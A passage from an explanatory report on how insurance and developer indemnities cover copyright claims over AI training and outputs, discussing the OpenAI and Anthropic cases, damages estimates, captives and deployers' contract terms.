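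Judge Stein set that order aside in February 2026, in *In re OpenAI* (Stein, 2026). He held that a defendant can deny willfulness, which the copyright owner must prove, without claiming that it believed its conduct was lawful. He did not decide whether the messages would show willfulness. The ruling protects communications with lawyers about legal advice but not ordinary messages between employees, which is why the public can now read Hecht's and Turley's messages.

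To keep those messages private, OpenAI gave up the natural answer to a charge of willfulness, which is that it believed in good faith that the copying was fair use. Its lawyers told the court that "we are not presenting a good-faith defense". If its employees testified that they had thought the copying was legal, the authors could again demand the lawyers' messages. OpenAI could face the same choice in a dispute with an insurer, where it might want to prove its good faith to keep its cover. Using legal advice as proof could expose that advice to the authors as well.

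The insurer has the burden of proving that an exclusion applies. Stein noted that a court can find an infringer neither willful nor innocent, in which case an exclusion for knowing wrongdoing probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI can also point out that courts have disagreed about training. Claims Journal's *Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) reported that the US government supports OpenAI's position. It is difficult to call a view reckless when the government shares it, although the government took its position years after most of the copying.

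These points help much less with the pirated books. The authors argue in their brief that OpenAI's staff knew the source was illegal when they downloaded the books. They add that OpenAI renamed the datasets from "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2" when it published its paper on GPT-3. No court has made a finding on these claims. If a court accepts them, an insurer would have far better evidence of knowing wrongdoing than Hecht's opinion of training.

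### Settlements and defense costs

Large copyright suits often settle, and a settlement usually contains no finding about what the defendant knew. Anthropic settled with the authors who sued it, and Frontier settled with the film and record companies. If a policy requires a final judgment before the insurer can refuse a claim, a developer that settles early can keep cover it might lose at trial. In California, section 533 could still defeat the claim.

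The unsealed statements are even less likely to end an insurer's duty to defend. The publishers could win on ordinary infringement without proving that anyone acted knowingly, so a claim that the policy might cover would remain in the suit until judgment or settlement. Policyholder Pulse notes that one such claim generally requires the insurer to defend the whole suit. The insurers that relied on the exclusions in Frontier's case admitted that they would still have to pay its legal expenses.

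A technology company can't assume that its insurers will have to defend it. In February 2026 a Delaware court held that a group of insurers did not have to defend Meta in thousands of suits alleging that its social media platforms had harmed children, according to Husch Blackwell's *Insurers Not Obligated to Defend Meta in Youth Social Media Lawsuits* (2026). Because Meta had designed the platforms deliberately, the court did not regard the resulting harm as an accident. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg questioned why the court should treat the deliberate design of software differently from that of any other product.

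An insurer might make the same argument about a deliberate decision to train on news articles, saying it was not an accident. But the accident requirement applies mainly to Coverage A of a general liability policy. Policies that cover copyright usually list infringement as a separate covered wrong, so the Meta ruling is a weaker precedent for copyright claims than it may seem.

### Old suits and new suits

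Under a claims-made policy, an AI exclusion from 2026 would not normally affect the New York Times's suit of December 2023, but it is harder to say whether it would affect newer suits. Bryant (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* that a large group of print and digital publishers sued the two companies in June 2026. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued them on 4 September, accusing them of copying the newspapers' articles, some from behind paywalls, to train and run ChatGPT, Copilot and Bing's AI features. Insurance Journal's *Seattle Times, Newsday Sue OpenAI, Microsoft, Alleging Copyright Infringement* (2026) noted that this suit resembles the New York Times's.

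That resemblance matters because many policies have a related-claims clause, which counts connected claims as one. Under many of these clauses, the insurer treats all the connected claims as made on the date of the earliest one, so a suit from September 2026 could fall under a 2023 policy.

Suppose a developer buys a $20 million policy every July, and its insurer first adds a broad AI exclusion in July 2026. If the Seattle Times suit counts as related to the New York Times suit, it falls under the 2023 policy, which has no AI exclusion. But the two suits must share that policy's $20 million, which three years of legal bills may already have used up. If the Seattle Times suit counts as new, it has a fresh $20 million limit, but the exclusion probably removes the cover.

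The wording of the related-claims clause can decide which policy applies. Film companies sent Frontier a demand in March 2020, and record companies began making similar claims in January 2021, in the next policy year. The insurers argued that the claims were related and therefore all belonged to the earlier year. Rennie disagreed and held that the clause only capped what the insurers had to pay, because it appeared in the part of the policy about limits and another section already determined when a claim was made. Under wording like Frontier's, the September 2026 suits would fall under the policy in force that month.

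Frontier wanted its claims to count as separate, but a developer with a new AI exclusion might want its claims to count as related. If it has also changed insurers since 2023, the old insurer has reason to call the new suits unrelated and the new insurer to call them related. Many new policies exclude claims connected with lawsuits that began before the policy did, so the new insurer might refuse cover even without an AI exclusion.

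A developer can reduce the uncertainty by reporting claims promptly and warning its insurer of similar claims it expects. Many policies then treat later suits as if they were filed on the date of the warning. Frontier did not tell its insurers about the film companies' demand until April 2021, after the policy for that year had expired, and it got no cover for those claims. Its insurers did not have to prove deliberate wrongdoing by Frontier.

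### The lack of a coverage ruling

OpenAI's and Microsoft's policies are not public, so only the companies, their insurers and their advisers can tell which of these clauses the policies contain. Press reports about OpenAI's cover rely on unnamed people who disagree about its size, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025).

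No lawsuit between a developer and its insurer over an AI copyright claim had become public by early December 2026. Abrams, who heads professional liability claims at the insurer Bowhead Specialty, found no decision on the subject in January 2024, shortly after the Times sued. She asked whether an insurer could rely on an intellectual property exclusion in a D&O policy if training turned out to be fair use. It probably could if the exclusion applies to any claim that alleges infringement, because the exclusion would then apply regardless of who wins.

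The lack of a coverage suit is weak evidence that insurers are paying. Companies and insurers often settle disputes privately or take them to arbitration. The fair use question was also still before Stein in mid-November, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Coverage suits can also come very late. BMG won $25 million from Cox before the two settled, and Cox's insurers, Hiscox and ACE, refused to contribute. Cox sued them in 2024, about ten years after BMG's original suit, according to TorrentFreak's *Cox Sues Insurers for Failing to Cover Landmark Piracy Lawsuit*.

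## How much of a developer's copyright exposure is insured?

Insurance probably covers very little of a developer's copyright exposure. The highest reported figure for OpenAI's AI insurance is $300 million, and Anthropic's settlement with book authors cost five times that. The news publishers' case could cost OpenAI and Microsoft even more, though almost certainly far less than the $1.62 trillion that simple multiplication can produce.

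### OpenAI's reported cover

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. According to Dey (2025), who summarized the report for Reuters, another source put the figure significantly lower. The newspaper's sources, all anonymous, agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI might lose in court. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) names Aon as the insurer, but Aon is a broker, so any payment would come from the insurers it found for OpenAI.

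Cover for "emerging AI risks" may not include copyright, since many policies exclude intellectual property. If it does, copyright claims might have to share the policy limit with other claims. Semafor mentions one of these other claims, a lawsuit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide, allegedly after using ChatGPT.

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that the insurance sector lacks "enough capacity" for companies that provide models. Capacity is the amount that insurers are willing to risk. A large company rarely buys all its coverage from one insurer. Its broker arranges a tower of policies, in which one insurer pays the first few million dollars of a loss, a second pays the next few million, and so on. If no insurer will risk more than $15 million on a developer, a $300 million tower needs at least 20 insurers and a $1.5 billion tower needs at least 100.

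Kalinich's concern about many losses at once, a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" as quoted by Asianet Newsable, also applies to copyright. One training run can copy the work of thousands of copyright owners, and developers often train on similar collections of web pages. An insurer with a $15 million share in each of five developers' towers could lose all $75 million after a single appeals court ruling.

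Semafor compares the situation to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers suffered large losses and then raised prices, narrowed cover and built better risk models. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Insurers could learn from a growing record of hacks because hacks happen to different companies at different times. But the legal question of whether training is fair use could be settled for most developers at once, and a longer record of claims won't help an insurer predict the answer.

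### The Anthropic settlement

The authors sued Anthropic in 2024. After Judge Alsup's split ruling, the company faced a December 2025 trial over what it owed for its library of pirated books, but it settled for $1.5 billion before trial. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5B Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The settlement is the largest known in an American copyright case.

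The settlement covers roughly 480,000 books, at about $3,100 per book. The library held more than seven million copies, but the pirate sites had many duplicates, and the settlement includes only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time.

Statutory damages for 480,000 books would range from a minimum of $360 million to a maximum of $72 billion for willful infringement. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is about four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Claims Journal put the potential damages at trial in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but that would require far more books than the settlement covers. Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. Martinez-Olguin rejected the objection, saying it did not rest on "a realistic assessment of the overall risks and rewards" of going to trial.

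The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million of the settlement and receive more than $101 million. The first payments to copyright owners, about $2,203.56 per book, were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). That is roughly 70 percent of each award, so a full award is about $3,150. Even after legal fees, this is slightly more than the average of $3,100, presumably because some owners never claimed their share. Anthropic's stock market listing made the last $450 million due within 30 days. If an author and a publisher disagree over how to split an award, the money stays in escrow until they resolve it, according to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

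Anthropic still has some exposure over the same books. Some authors and publishers opted out of the settlement and are suing separately. Each of them can ask for up to $150,000 per book if they prove willful infringement. The settlement also covers only past conduct and does not release claims over text that Claude writes.

EconoFact treats Anthropic's settlement as a sign of what is at stake for developers, because training a model requires an enormous amount of text. The settlement does show how quickly awards add up over hundreds of thousands of works. But Anthropic had already won on training, and it paid because it got the books from pirate sites. A developer that bought its books would not have faced this bill. The closest parallel is the authors' case against OpenAI, which also concerns books from a pirate site.

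### How much the insurers paid

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for the settlement, Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers was covering the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. A year earlier, a person familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times that Anthropic was partly using its own funds.

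Both descriptions are consistent with insurers having paid a lot or very little. If Anthropic had $300 million of cover, the highest figure reported for OpenAI, and its insurers paid all of it, they would have covered a fifth of the bill and left Anthropic to pay $1.2 billion. They may well have paid less, because the pirated copies gave them better grounds than usual for refusing.

Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. The company adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). These warnings concern disasters such as someone using a model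 to develop weapons, not copyright. Companies list as many risks as they can in a prospectus because investors find it hard to sue over a risk they were told about. The settlement is much better evidence of how little copyright cover a developer has.

### The possible bill in the news case

The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Damages would total $8.1 billion at the minimum of $750 per work and $1.62 trillion at the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement. If OpenAI's $300 million in insurance covered copyright claims and none of it went to legal fees, it would pay the minimum for 400,000 works, fewer than 4 percent of the total.

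But 10.8 million is the number of works the publishers are suing over, not the number that anyone has shown OpenAI or Microsoft copied. PPC Land traces the figure to OpenAI's brief. According to that brief, the publishers' own experts contend that only 6.3 million of the works were used in training, and there is no evidence that anyone copied the other 4.5 million. (The publishers might still win damages for some of those if they can prove that a chatbot fetched them from the web.)

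The table shows how much the total depends on what a court counts. Its last row assumes that the Times published one issue a day from 1928 to 2024, the period its claims cover.

| What the court counts | Number of awards | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every work the publishers assert | 10.8 million | $8.1 billion | $324 billion | $1.62 trillion |
| Works their experts place in training data | 6.3 million | $4.7 billion | $189 billion | $945 billion |
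| The Times's articles only | 6.03 million | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| The Times's daily issues only | About 35,000 | $26 million | $1.05 billion | $5.25 billion |

The Times and the Daily News papers are asking Judge Stein to find infringement without a trial only for articles that closely match the defendants' copies. At least 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the copy, and the two texts must share a run of 16 words. A jury would decide whether the defendants infringed the other works.

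To claim statutory damages, a publisher must generally have registered the copyright before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Suppose OpenAI copied an article in 2019 to train one model, the publisher registered it in 2021, and OpenAI used it again in 2022 for another model. Courts usually treat the second use as a continuation of the first, so the publisher cannot claim statutory damages for either. It would have to prove its actual losses or OpenAI's profits instead.

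Daily newspapers commonly register a month of issues together, so the Times probably registered most of its articles in time. Websites without a print edition had no comparably cheap way to register until July 2024, when the Copyright Office began accepting group registrations for news sites. That earlier gap probably affects Ziff Davis and The Intercept more than the Times.

The publishers accuse the defendants of copying at five stages, including acquisition, training and the chatbots' answers. They can win only one award per article, even if it was copied at every stage. If OpenAI and Microsoft infringed an article's copyright together, they owe that award jointly. The publishers then cannot collect it twice, but they can collect all of it from Microsoft if OpenAI cannot pay.

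The publishers have asked Stein to count damages per article rather than per issue. For the Times, the difference is a factor of about 170. The federal appeals court for New York decides such questions by looking at how the copyright owner issued the works. In 2010 it held that a music album is a compilation, so someone who copies all its songs owes only one award. In 2016 it allowed separate awards for songs that record companies had also released individually.

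By that reasoning, a recent Times article should count separately because it has its own web page, but an article from 1950 might not, because it originally appeared only as part of a newspaper. The Times can reply that readers can now open old articles individually in its online archive, and the answer may depend on whether that counts as issuing them separately. If the two-thirds of Times works from before 1981 were counted by issue and the rest by article, there would be about two million awards, worth $1.5 billion at the statutory minimum.

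That is still five times the cover reported for OpenAI. If every Times article were counted by issue and Stein or a jury awarded the minimum, OpenAI would owe $26 million, which its insurance might cover in full. Even at $3,100 per issue, the average in the Anthropic settlement, it would owe about $109 million. An insurer deciding what to charge OpenAI should therefore care more about how judges treat compilations than about most of the quotations that made the news.

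A jury can also award far more than the minimum per work when it disapproves of the defendant. In 2019 a Virginia jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion, or about $99,830 for each of 10,017 songs, although an appeals court later threw out the damages. But juries have little experience of cases with millions of works, and a judge would probably not let an award of hundreds of billions of dollars stand.

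The publishers also claim that OpenAI removed copyright notices from their articles, which could increase the damages. Federal law sets damages for this at $2,500 to $25,000 per violation and does not require the works to be registered. If each of the 6.3 million works involved one violation, the minimum would be almost $16 billion, more than three times the minimum for infringement. However, the publishers must show that the removal was intentional. OpenAI answers that its software extracts readable text from web pages and that any loss of notices is a side effect. In 2024 a federal court in New York dismissed a similar claim by the news sites Raw Story and AlterNet because they had not shown the kind of harm needed to sue.

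The news case also has a rough counterpart to Anthropic's pirated books. OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, under a license that restricted it to noncommercial language education, research and technology development. Even if Stein rules that training is fair use, he could find that OpenAI had no right to use this collection for a commercial product. At $750 per article, the damages would be about $1.35 billion. But OpenAI got the collection under a license rather than from a pirate site, and it can argue that this part of the dispute is about a contract rather than copyright.

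### Self-insurance and captives

OpenAI has considered "self-insurance", setting aside investors' money to pay claims. According to Dey, it has also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Fenwick lists captives among the ways a business can fill the gaps that AI exclusions leave.

Formally, a captive works much like an ordinary insurer. The parent company provides capital, gets a license from a state or foreign regulator, and pays the captive a premium each year. The captive issues a policy, invests the premiums and pays claims. Because the parent helps write the policy, the policy can cover risks that other insurers exclude, such as copyright claims over training data.

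Suppose a developer pays its captive $100 million a year for five years and then loses a copyright case for $800 million. Ignoring interest and expenses, the captive has $500 million and pays all of it, and the developer pays the other $300 million directly. The whole $800 million comes from the developer and its shareholders, who would have been no worse off if the company had kept the $500 million in a bank account.

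Now suppose an outside insurer had sold the developer a $500 million limit for $50 million a year. After five years, the developer has paid $250 million in premiums. The insurer pays $500 million toward the judgment and the developer pays $300 million. The case has cost the developer $550 million including premiums, and the insurer has lost $250 million. Unlike the captive, the outside insurer took on some of the developer's risk. American courts generally don't let a company deduct premiums for a captive that insures only its parent, because the company hasn't transferred the risk.

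A captive is still useful because its money is ring-fenced, so managers can't easily spend it on computer chips. It can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If the captive in the example had bought reinsurance for the last $200 million of its $500 million limit, outsiders would have borne that part of the loss. But reinsurers worry about the same correlated losses as other insurers, so the shortage of capacity that Kalinich describes would probably also limit how much reinsurance a captive could buy.

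Starting a captive now would do little to protect developers from the lawsuits they already face. When OpenAI discussed one in 2025, the Times had been suing it for almost two years, so paying premiums for that case would have meant setting aside money for a claim it already knew about. A captive also doesn't limit what the developer owes. If the captive runs out of money, the publishers can still collect the rest from the developer.

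### Who can pay without insurance

Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2025. The $8.1 billion minimum for all 10.8 million works equals about a month of that profit, so losing insurance against copyright claims would change very little for the company. The maximum figures in the table would be a serious problem even for Microsoft, but no insurance market could cover them.

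Anthropic is now much better able to pay its own legal bills. When the Financial Times published its report, the settlement equaled almost 5 percent of the $32 billion the company had raised. By the time of the prospectus, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The settlement is just over 1 percent of the amount raised. Anthropic can't spend all of this money on lawsuits, because it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

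Semafor reported that OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by October 2025. An $8.1 billion judgment would be more than an eighth of that, and OpenAI had already spent some of the money. It could probably raise more, but new investors would want to know how much of their money would go to publishers.

A small developer has none of these options. If the court counted each article separately, the start-up that copied two million articles would owe at least $1.5 billion, which is as much as Anthropic paid. If the start-up has a $5 million tech E&O policy and legal fees count against the limit, the fees alone could use up the cover before trial. A captive would not help, because the start-up has no spare money to put into one.

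A lawsuit can ruin a small developer long before any judgment. Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020, and Ross shut down in January 2021, saying that the suit had prevented it from raising money. Four years later, Judge Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed. For a start-up like Ross, the most valuable part of an insurance policy is that it pays for legal defense, so a broad exclusion like Berkley's hurts small developers more than it hurts Anthropic or Microsoft.

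When an uninsured start-up fails, its investors lose their investment but don't normally have to pay its debts. The copyright owners then collect whatever is left, which may be nothing, so those who want to be paid have their own reason to want small developers insured.

### Executives and shareholders

Copyright owners can also sue executives personally for taking part in infringement, as the music publishers have done with Benjamin Mann and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The company usually pays for its executives' defense, and its D&O insurer may reimburse it. If the company is bankrupt, the insurer may pay the executives directly. This protection matters most at a small developer, which is more likely to run out of money, but private companies' D&O policies often exclude intellectual property claims.

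Shareholders can sue a company's leaders on its behalf, for example by alleging that they let employees download pirated books. Any damages go to the company. Delaware law, which governs many American companies, does not allow a company to reimburse its directors for damages they pay to the company itself. Without D&O insurance, the directors would have to pay those damages themselves.

Anthropic's directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs are rising, according to Sellers. Copyright may be part of the reason, but most companies pay more for D&O insurance when they go public, because they gain many new shareholders who can sue. People who bought the new shares can recover losses caused by a false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them.

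Anthropic has reduced that risk by telling investors about the copyright problem. It states in its prospectus that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training, and that it believes in good faith that its practices are fair use (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). The first statement makes it hard for a shareholder to claim later that Anthropic didn't disclose the risk. The second could cause trouble if Anthropic's internal messages resemble Hecht's, because investors could cite any sign that its executives privately doubted their fair use defense as evidence that the statement was false. The D&O insurer might then have to pay for a dispute that started with copyright.

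## What does the retreat mean for companies that use AI?

A company that uses AI has much less to lose in a copyright case than one that develops it, and the developer may pay its costs. The large developers promise to defend their paying business customers against copyright claims, and a company whose insurance excludes AI has to rely on that promise. But a customer can lose this protection by changing a setting or editing an output.

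### How a deployer can infringe copyright

The most obvious way for a company to infringe copyright with AI is to publish an output that copies someone's work, as the furniture retailer did with its picture of a sofa. Two photographers can take similar pictures independently, so the copyright owner has to show copying and not just resemblance. If the model's training data included the photograph, the owner has a good argument that the model copied it. The retailer will struggle to rebut that argument because it doesn't know what data the developer used to train the model.

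Software companies run the same risk with code. According to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), code from its products "may be subject to third party licenses", including open source licenses. A company that puts such code in its product and ignores the license may infringe copyright.

A company can also infringe copyright by entering protected material into a model. An employee who pastes a subscribers-only market report into a chatbot to get a summary has copied the report. The copying may be fair use, or the company's subscription may permit it, but some subscriptions forbid it. The report's owner will rarely find out unless the company publishes the summary.

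Some companies fine-tune a developer's model, which means training it further on material they choose. If that material belongs to other people, the company is in much the same legal position as a developer, though on a smaller scale. A firm that fine-tuned a model on a rival's tax guides and then used it to sell tax advice would have trouble distinguishing itself from Ross, which lost to Thomson Reuters after training a competing tool on Westlaw's summaries.

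A copyright owner could also sue a deployer merely for using a model that the developer trained on copied works. That claim is weak against most deployers, because they send requests to the developer's computers and never hold the training data or the model. A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines would be at greater risk if a court decided that the model itself contains copies.

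Copyright owners have mostly sued developers so far, and deployers rarely appear in the data, as Sellers wrote. Court records alone can't give an exact number of suits against deployers, because a complaint about a copied photograph doesn't have to mention AI. Many such disputes also end with a demand letter and a payment. Owners have a reason to prefer suing developers, since one suit can cover millions of works.

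### What the developers promise

An indemnity is a contractual promise by one company to pay another's losses from a given kind of claim. The law firm Proskauer reported that by the end of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Adobe, Shutterstock and IBM all offered one for AI outputs, but generally not to users of free versions. If an employee writes the company's advertisements with a free chatbot account, the company therefore usually has no indemnity for them, even if it also pays for a business account.

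| Developer | Customers and products | Claims over training | Claims over outputs | Cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Paying customers of "covered products" | Not in its copyright commitment | Yes | Any cap is in the customer's licensing agreement |
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Arguably | Yes | None in the May 2025 agreement |
| Google | Paying customers of listed products | Yes | Yes, if unmodified | Any cap is in the customer's main agreement |
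| Anthropic | Paying commercial customers | Yes | Yes | None |

OpenAI's output indemnity names three versions of ChatGPT and customers of its API, which lets their own software use OpenAI's models. It does not name ChatGPT Business, so a company on that plan would have to rely on OpenAI's more general promise about its services. OpenAI also gives no indemnity for test versions of its products or for a feature that creates synthetic voices.

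Google Cloud publishes a list of the services its indemnity covers, including Gemini in Google Workspace. For models that make pictures and video, such as Imagen and Veo, the indemnity covers only the generally available versions, so customers have none for what a preview version makes. Customers may also need to match old product names to new ones, because by April 2026 Google Cloud had renamed the Vertex AI API the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform API (Google Cloud, 2026).

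Google and Anthropic are the clearest about covering training. Google Cloud describes its protection as "two-pronged", for claims over its use of training data and claims over generated output. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer's use of the service expressly includes the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI's superseded *Business Terms* also named training data, but its May 2025 services agreement refers only to claims that "the Services infringe". A customer could still argue that a service infringes if its training did. The difference will matter little while copyright owners' training claims against deployers are so weak.

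A cap on what the supplier will pay could matter more. Software suppliers often limit their liability to a customer to a year's fees. Anthropic does too, but it exempts the indemnity from the limit, so a customer that pays $20,000 a year and faces a $500,000 copyright claim can ask Anthropic to cover all of it.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also exempts the output indemnity from any cap and bars OpenAI from materially reducing that protection without the customer's written consent. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer agreement took effect in January 2026, so customers should check that their own version still contains both provisions.

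### How a customer can lose the indemnity

OpenAI can refuse a claim if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters, citations or safety features. It can therefore refuse a claim from a customer who never noticed a filter, as well as from one who switched it off.

Microsoft's requirements are more detailed. They apply to products whose safety settings the customer can change, such as the Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what the customer must do:

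- Give the model a standing instruction to avoid copyright infringement.
- Test its own product for output that reproduces other people's content, fix any significant problem and keep a report.
- For text generation, switch on the filters that block known protected text and attempts to trick the model.

A customer that asks Microsoft to defend a claim has to prove that it did all this. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) explains that leaving the default settings alone is not enough. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows Microsoft's licensing, concluded that few customers would meet the conditions. That may be too pessimistic about customers who only use a Copilot with fixed safety settings, since these extra requirements don't apply to them. A software company that builds a product on Azure has much more to do, and if it didn't test before launch, it can't produce the report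 afterward.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic can all refuse to indemnify a customer who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe, so a customer can lose protection through carelessness as well as deliberate copying. Suppose a designer asks an image generator for "something very close to" a famous film poster. The developer would only have to show that any sensible designer would have noticed the risk. An insurer relying on an exclusion for knowing wrongdoing would have to prove what the designer knew, so insurance could pay for the claim when the indemnity doesn't. In an undated copy of Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, the customer also loses protection if it keeps using an output after the owner complains.

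The developers differ most over edited outputs, which is a problem for companies that use AI because almost all of them edit what a model produces. OpenAI's promise does not apply if the customer modified the output or used it "in combination with products or services" from anyone else. Read literally, this would rule out cropping a picture or putting a paragraph on the company's own website. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the customer's changes, so a retailer that cropped a copied photograph should still be protected against a claim over the part it kept. Microsoft is the most generous, allowing customers to modify an output unless they know, or should know, that the result is likely to infringe.

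Anthropic's indemnity has an odd exclusion for claims that arise from the customer's "violations of law". Copyright infringement is a violation of law, so a literal reading would cancel the indemnity altogether. An arbitrator would probably reject that reading because it would make the indemnity meaningless.

All four developers exclude trademark claims over outputs used in business. TechTarget's *Microsoft Copilot Copyright Commitment explained* gives the example of a company that asks Copilot for an original logo and gets one that resembles an existing trademark. Owners often sue over copyright and trademark together, so the developer may pay for only part of a company's case.

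None of the four protects a customer that put in material it had no right to use. Anthropic also requires the customer to defend it against claims over that material, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar clause for the customer's content and applications. If the owner of the market report sued both the developer and the employer of the person who pasted it in, the employer might have to pay the developer's lawyers as well as its own. Many liability policies exclude debts that a company owes only because of a contract, so the employer's insurer might not reimburse the developer's legal fees.

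### One claim and three possible payers

Suppose a software company sells accounting firms a writing assistant that runs on a developer's model through the API. The assistant writes a newsletter that closely repeats passages from 20 tax guides, and their publisher sues the software company. If each guide is a separate work and the infringement is not willful, statutory damages would be between $15,000 and $600,000. The company settles for $200,000 after spending $300,000 on legal fees.

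The software company has a tech E&O policy that covers copyright claims, with a $2 million limit and a $50,000 deductible that applies to both legal fees and settlements. The table compares that policy with the same policy plus a broad AI exclusion like Berkley's.

| The developer's response | Developer pays | No AI exclusion | AI exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts the whole claim | $500,000 | Insurer $0, company $0 | Insurer $0, company $0 |
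| Accepts 60 percent | $300,000 | Insurer $150,000, company $50,000 | Insurer $0, company $200,000 |
| Refuses | $0 | Insurer $450,000, company $50,000 | Insurer $0, company $500,000 |

The developer might accept only part of the claim if the software company had loaded some of the guides into the assistant's reference library. The model would then have copied some passages from the guides the company supplied and the rest from its training data.

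The exclusion costs the software company nothing if the developer pays everything, but it raises the company's bill from $50,000 to $500,000 if the developer refuses. Heffernan Insurance Brokers' *Hidden AI Risk* (2026) warned technology companies in August that insurers were still deciding how tech E&O policies should treat AI and might add exclusions. A company that builds on someone else's model should therefore read the developer's indemnity and its own insurance policy together, because it needs each most when the other doesn't pay.

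If the software company in this example uses OpenAI's API, the indemnity may not cover it. OpenAI's terms exclude outputs combined with products that OpenAI didn't provide, and API customers nearly always combine the output with their own products. An arbitrator might limit the exclusion to cases in which the combination caused the infringement, because OpenAI could hardly have meant to offer API customers an indemnity that almost none of them could use. But the company would have to argue this while the publisher's suit was under way.

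Delay is expensive for the software company even if the developer eventually pays. Suppose the developer takes six months to decide, and legal fees reach $100,000 by then. Without an AI exclusion, an insurer with a duty to defend would pay everything above the deductible in the meantime. It could later try to recover that money from the developer, because an insurer that pays a claim usually takes over the policyholder's right to pursue others for it. With the exclusion, the software company has to pay the $100,000 itself.

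The company should tell the developer and the insurer about the suit at once. Anthropic can refuse to pay if late notice seriously harms the defense, and a claims-made insurer can often refuse a claim reported after the policy ends. Both may also want control of the case. OpenAI and Anthropic insist on choosing the lawyers and negotiating any settlement, while liability insurers commonly refuse to pay for a settlement they did not approve. If the developer is paying only 60 percent, the company needs the insurer's agreement before letting the developer settle.

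The publisher might also sue the accounting firms, since they sent out the newsletter. If the software company promised to indemnify its customers, it may not be able to recover everything it owes them. Anthropic's indemnity covers the software company and its staff but not its customers, and the software company's insurer may exclude promises made by contract. The company would then have to pay the accounting firms' bills itself, whether or not its policy had an AI exclusion.

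### When the developer cannot pay

An uncapped indemnity is still worth only as much as the developer can pay. Microsoft and Anthropic could afford the $500,000 tax guide claim and thousands like it. An indemnity from a start-up with a $5 million insurance policy and a lawsuit of its own is worth much less. If the start-up went bankrupt and its ordinary creditors received ten cents on the dollar, the software company would recover only $50,000 of the $500,000.

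Claims against a developer's customers could also arrive together. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business customers, and copyright owners sue one in every 200 of them after a major ruling. At $500,000 each, the 500 claims would cost the developer $250 million on top of whatever it owed in its own case. A ruling only against training would weaken the developer but give owners little claim against its customers. If the court ruled that a model's answers infringe, the developer would owe damages and its customers would be easier to sue.

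Insurers exclude AI partly because they fear that one faulty model could lead to many claims. If that happens, a company whose insurance excludes AI must rely on the developer for compensation while hundreds of other customers are seeking it too.

A developer facing a large claim might also withdraw the product. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, if an infringement claim is likely, OpenAI must either obtain the right for customers to keep using the service, or replace or change it. If neither is practical, OpenAI can end the contract and refund any prepaid fees for unused services. The software company would still lose the income from an assistant that no longer worked.

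A company that uses AI can reduce its risk by choosing which vendor will cover its legal claims. Microsoft promised to defend customers of its Azure OpenAI Service and pay adverse judgments over the service's outputs. A company that uses OpenAI's models through Azure can make its claim against Microsoft, which is richer than OpenAI, but it must meet Microsoft's stricter conditions. Those conditions seem worth accepting for a company that would have tested its product anyway.

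### What a deployer can check at renewal

Lucas told brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (November 2026) that most of their clients had not checked their cover. The best time to check is at renewal, because the client can then switch insurers.

A company can start by comparing its policy's definition of AI with a list of the tools its staff use, including AI features in office software, since some exclusions apply to much more than generative AI. Fenwick recommends reading the definitions, exclusions and application materials together. The list also helps the company complete the insurer's application form accurately. If it says it doesn't use generative AI when some of its marketing team does, the insurer may have a reason to cancel the policy later.

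A company could also negotiate the phrase that connects the exclusion to the claim. If its insurer proposes to exclude losses "in any way involving" AI, it could ask for "arising out of" or, better, for wording that applies only if AI was the main cause. That change could determine who pays in the case of the designer who used a chatbot to check a caption's spelling, but it would not help the furniture retailer.

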